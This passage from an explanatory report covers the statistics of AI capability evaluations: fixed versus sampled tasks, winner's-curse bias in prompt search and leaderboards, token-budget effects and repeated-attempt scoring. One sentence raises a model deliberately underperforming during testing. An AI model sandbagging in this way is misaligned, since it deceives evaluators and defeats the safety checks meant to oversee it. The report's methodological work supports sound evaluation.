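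With only one model, σ²ₘ drops out, and the index depends only on the distance to the threshold in standard errors. For a score of 40% on 20 tasks and a threshold of 50%, the index is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.012), or 0.45. That is too high, because error in the score tends to inflate the squared distance. The usual correction subtracts the error variance from the squared distance. Here 0.01 − 0.012 is negative, so the corrected index is zero. The index would be the same for a score of 60%, so it doesn't show which side of the threshold the model is on. For a decision about one model, q or the upper bound is more useful.

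### When the tasks are not a sample

Evaluators can object that they did not intend their tasks to be a random sample. They may have chosen each one because it is a necessary step toward a particular harm. To break into a company's network, for example, an attacker might have to find a flaw, write an exploit, avoid detection, move to other machines and copy out the data. If a model cannot do one of these steps, it cannot carry out the attack alone.

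If the tasks are the five steps of a single attack, the average pass rate is the wrong summary. A model that passes four of the steps 90% of the time and always fails the fifth averages 72%, but it can never complete the attack. A model that passes each step 72% of the time has the same average and, if the steps are independent, completes the attack in 0.72⁵, or about 19%, of attempts.

When the tasks are fixed, the way to gain precision is to repeat runs. In the 20-task example, the interval for those tasks alone is ±15 points with one run per task and ±5 points with ten. When Messing allowed for new graders and temperatures even though the claim was about a fixed panel, the 95% intervals were too wide and contained the right value 99% to 100% of the time. NIST lets evaluators choose between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, as long as they state which one they are reporting.

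This defense is sound if the steps really are necessary and the tasks represent them fully. Both conditions are demanding. An attacker who gets stuck at one step may be able to buy a tool for it or hire someone. And a single task seldom covers a whole step. Twenty failed attempts to exploit one program put an upper bound of 14% on the pass rate for that program, but they give no bound for other programs. Unless the claim is about that program only, the evaluator has a sample of one. (A low score may also reflect poor prompts or tools, which the next section discusses.)

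Treating the tasks as fixed, rather than as a sample from a larger set, is easier to defend when the model succeeds. One of the cyber evaluations Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1 is named after a single browser version, Firefox 147. A model that could reliably break into a widely used browser would be dangerous even if it could break into nothing else, so the evaluator would not need a sample of browsers to reach that conclusion.

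Small sets are also good enough when the effect is large. If one model passes none of 20 tasks and its successor passes 16, the Wilson intervals are 0% to 16% and 58% to 92%, so the first model is clearly below a 50% threshold and the second is above it. The interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, but its lower end of 5.3 hours is enough to show that the model had passed a four-hour threshold on METR's kind of task. The interval could not show whether the model had passed a 24-hour threshold, and METR's set had no tasks longer than 30 hours to help test this.

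## When the evaluator searches for the best prompt

A dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to measure what a determined user could get out of a model. Such a user will try many prompts and keep whichever works, so the target is close to the maximum over prompts, as in the "at least once" reading of "can", rather than the average over all reasonable wordings.

An evaluator estimating a model's average performance should treat differences between prompts as error. An estimate of its ceiling should include the real differences, because the more the prompts differ, the further the best one lies above the average. Generalizability theory can supply the variance components, but it deals with averages, so estimating a maximum takes another formula.

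### The expected maximum

If an evaluator tries K prompts and their scores follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be

mean + E[max Z] × standard deviation

Here E[max Z] is the average largest value among K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. With ten prompts and a standard deviation of 4 points, the best score should be about 6 points above the average (1.54 × 4). Trying 100 prompts instead would add only about 4 more points.

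The formula is a poor guide to how far rewording can raise a score, because rewordings lower scores more than they raise them. In *Brittlebench*, the best change in each group beat the original wording by at most 1.5 points on average for the two commercial models, and by at most 3.2 points for any model. Some of that small gain must be luck. But a determined user can rewrite the prompt after each failure or add tools, which may raise scores well above those from any prompt in the original set.

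### Real differences and lucky scores

The formula uses the standard deviation of the measured scores, which includes noise. If s² is the variance of the prompts' true pass rates and e² is the variance of the measurement noise, the measured variance is s² + e². On average, only the fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the best prompt's lead is real. If all ten prompts were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 4 points, the best prompt would still appear 6 points above the average.

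When the evaluator tests every prompt on the same items, the noise comes only from the item-by-prompt interaction and the runs. These variance components are 0.004 and 0.166 in the invented four-item example, so the noise has a variance of 0.170/n for n items with one run each. The table applies this formula to ten prompts whose true pass rates have a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Items used to choose the prompt | Measured lead of the best prompt | Its real lead |
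|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 8.8 points | 4.3 points |
| 400 | 6.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Unlimited | 6.2 points | 6.2 points |

Using few items inflates the winning prompt's score and makes it more likely that another prompt is actually better. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from choosing and scoring prompts on the same data, and that it arises even though the model's parameters stay fixed while researchers compare prompts.

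*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect with small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of items. Hu and Tang then tested the final instruction on 600 other items. When the fixed set had 16 items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on the other items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

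The gains can be entirely false. When the loop started from an instruction that was already good, scores on the 16 items rose by 12.5 points on one classification task and 14.1 on another, while accuracy on the other items fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a published prompt optimizer. With 16 items, it appeared to gain 38.8 points on sorting questions by type, but the real gain was 19.2. On sorting bank customers' queries, it appeared to gain 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

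Searching on a small set can still make sense, because scoring each prompt costs less and leaves money for trying more prompts. GEPA's real gain on the question-sorting task was about 19 points whether it used 16 items or 256, though another optimizer, MIPROv2, gained 11.4 points with the larger set and only 5.8 with the smaller one. But it is a mistake to report the score from the search as the result.

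### Scoring the winner again

The simplest remedy is to score the chosen prompt on fresh items. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items took a tenth as much compute as the search and removed the average bias. The typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, still about as large as a typical gain. Measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred items.

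Fresh runs on the same items are a weaker remedy. They remove the advantage a prompt gained from lucky runs, but not the advantage it gained by happening to suit those items. Fresh runs are enough if the claim covers only those items.

Dangerous-capability tasks are so scarce that an evaluator may have none to set aside for choosing a prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting the available items many times, each time using one part to choose among a fixed shortlist of prompts and the other for scoring. Its broader aim is to estimate the average performance on new tasks that someone would get by searching with a given budget and using the prompt the search returns. This suits a threat assessment because attackers also have budgets. But in the paper's main experiments, the method blends the prompts, giving one that scores 10 points higher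 than another only about 11% more weight. The result is close to the shortlist's average, so an evaluator who wants to know the best performance the model can reach would need to favor the best prompts much more strongly.

Another remedy is shrinkage, which moves the winner's score toward the mean by multiplying its lead by s²/(s² + e²). In the 100-item row of the table, this reduces the measured lead from 8.8 points to 4.3. The evaluator can estimate s² by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured scores. For single rounds with 16 items, Hu and Tang found that shrinkage brought the winners' average lead to within 0.6 points of their lead on other items, while the gap without it was 5.0 points. Shrinkage can't fully correct a score after many rounds on the same items, because the errors build up. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that some resampling corrections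 underestimated the winner when the candidates were nearly tied, and that a clear winner usually needed no correction.

### The best of 27 models

Leaderboards have the same problem, because the model at the top is partly there by luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly drawing tasks at random and ranking the models again. Their estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, where two of 173 entries tied for first with 79.2%, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

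A developer can add to this luck by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it launched Llama 4. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

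Simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested that such a search could add 50 to 100 points. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that this figure depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and notes that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. LMArena has an interest in the dispute, and so do many of the researchers, who work at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard.

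Messing used the expected-maximum formula to estimate how many points a developer could gain from noise by publishing the best of 27 variants.

| Who judges the answers | Gain at a median of 163 votes per model | Projected gain at 3,464 votes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 45 points | 10 points |
| One model grader, one wording of its instructions | 56 points | 41 points |
| Three model graders, five wordings | 32 points | 7 points |

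The second column of results is more relevant to a real launch, because the median model has 3,464 votes at that point. The 10 points for human voting are close to LMArena's estimate, so LMArena seems to be right about the size of the luck. A lead of 10 points corresponds to winning about 51% of votes against an equal model, and 41 points to about 56%. With one grader and one wording, more votes help little, because the developer can still choose the variant that suits that grader.

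The variants may also differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical comment, argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable as long as the public gets the winning variant, but Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this. LMArena also promised a version of the fresh-data remedy. If a developer has tested more than ten variants at once, the score will stay provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive after release.

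### Searching too little

Testing on fresh data gives a fair score for the prompt the evaluator found, but it doesn't show how the model would do with better prompts that nobody tried. If the evaluator tries too few prompts, or uses weak tools or too little computing time, the model's best possible performance will look lower than it is.

The same prompt may not get the best performance from every model. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that tuning the prompt separately for each model generally raised scores and could change the models' ranking. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that most of eight models improved on chess puzzles with at least one prompt optimizer, but no optimizer was best for every model.

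For agents, the compute limit may matter more than the prompt's wording. In the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the number of tokens that models could use. The table shows the average gain for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain |
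|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Models do much better on cyberattack tasks when they are allowed more tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which a determined attacker could easily afford. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, 80% of the time, the best models complete tasks about 2 hours long with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours long with a limit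 of 50 million. If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, that score is only a lower bound, and a model that looks safely below a threshold may not be.

Telling models whether their answers are right also raises scores. When McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, the share solved rose by 25 points with this feedback but only 9 without it. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker, who can see whether an exploit works, but less realistic for open-ended expert questions. The researchers counted a question as solved if any submission was correct, so achieving even the 9-point gain in practice would require someone to pick out the right answer.

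A model that deliberately performs below its ability during testing creates a bias that no variance component can reveal.

### Many attempts at the same task

An attacker can also run the same prompt many times. The earlier formula for at least one success in k runs, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, applies to a single item with pass rate p. To get the expected share of items solved, the evaluator has to average it over the items:

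share solved at least once = 1 − average of (1 − p)ᵏ

When items have different pass rates, putting their average into the single-item formula gives too high an answer, because extra attempts add little on easy or very hard items. Both sets of items in the next table have an average pass rate of 10%. In the second set, the pass rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 1.8, and half are below about 1.4%.

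| Attempts per item | Every item at 10% | Pass rates vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 34% |
| 100 | more than 99% | 57% |
| 1,000 | more than 99% | 73% |

In the second set, after the first ten attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts removes a little over a third of the remaining failures. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that the unsolved share shrinks as a power of the number of attempts, k, whenever the distribution of pass rates has a suitable tail near zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in small models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems. The chance of solving each problem approached 1 exponentially fast as attempts increased, but a few very hard problems slowed the average.

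When the total number of tokens is fixed, making more attempts means making each one shorter. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long. With ten attempts, the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one success rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and the newest models did worse with ten short attempts. An evaluator looking for a model's best performance should therefore try both one long attempt and many short ones.

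Evaluators can sometimes forecast the result of many attempts from fewer. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the single-attempt pass rates and use it to calculate the share of items solved. On synthetic data, this took 100 to 10,000 times less compute than extending the trend in the average. The forecast depends most on items with pass rates near zero, where the evaluator has seen few successes or none.
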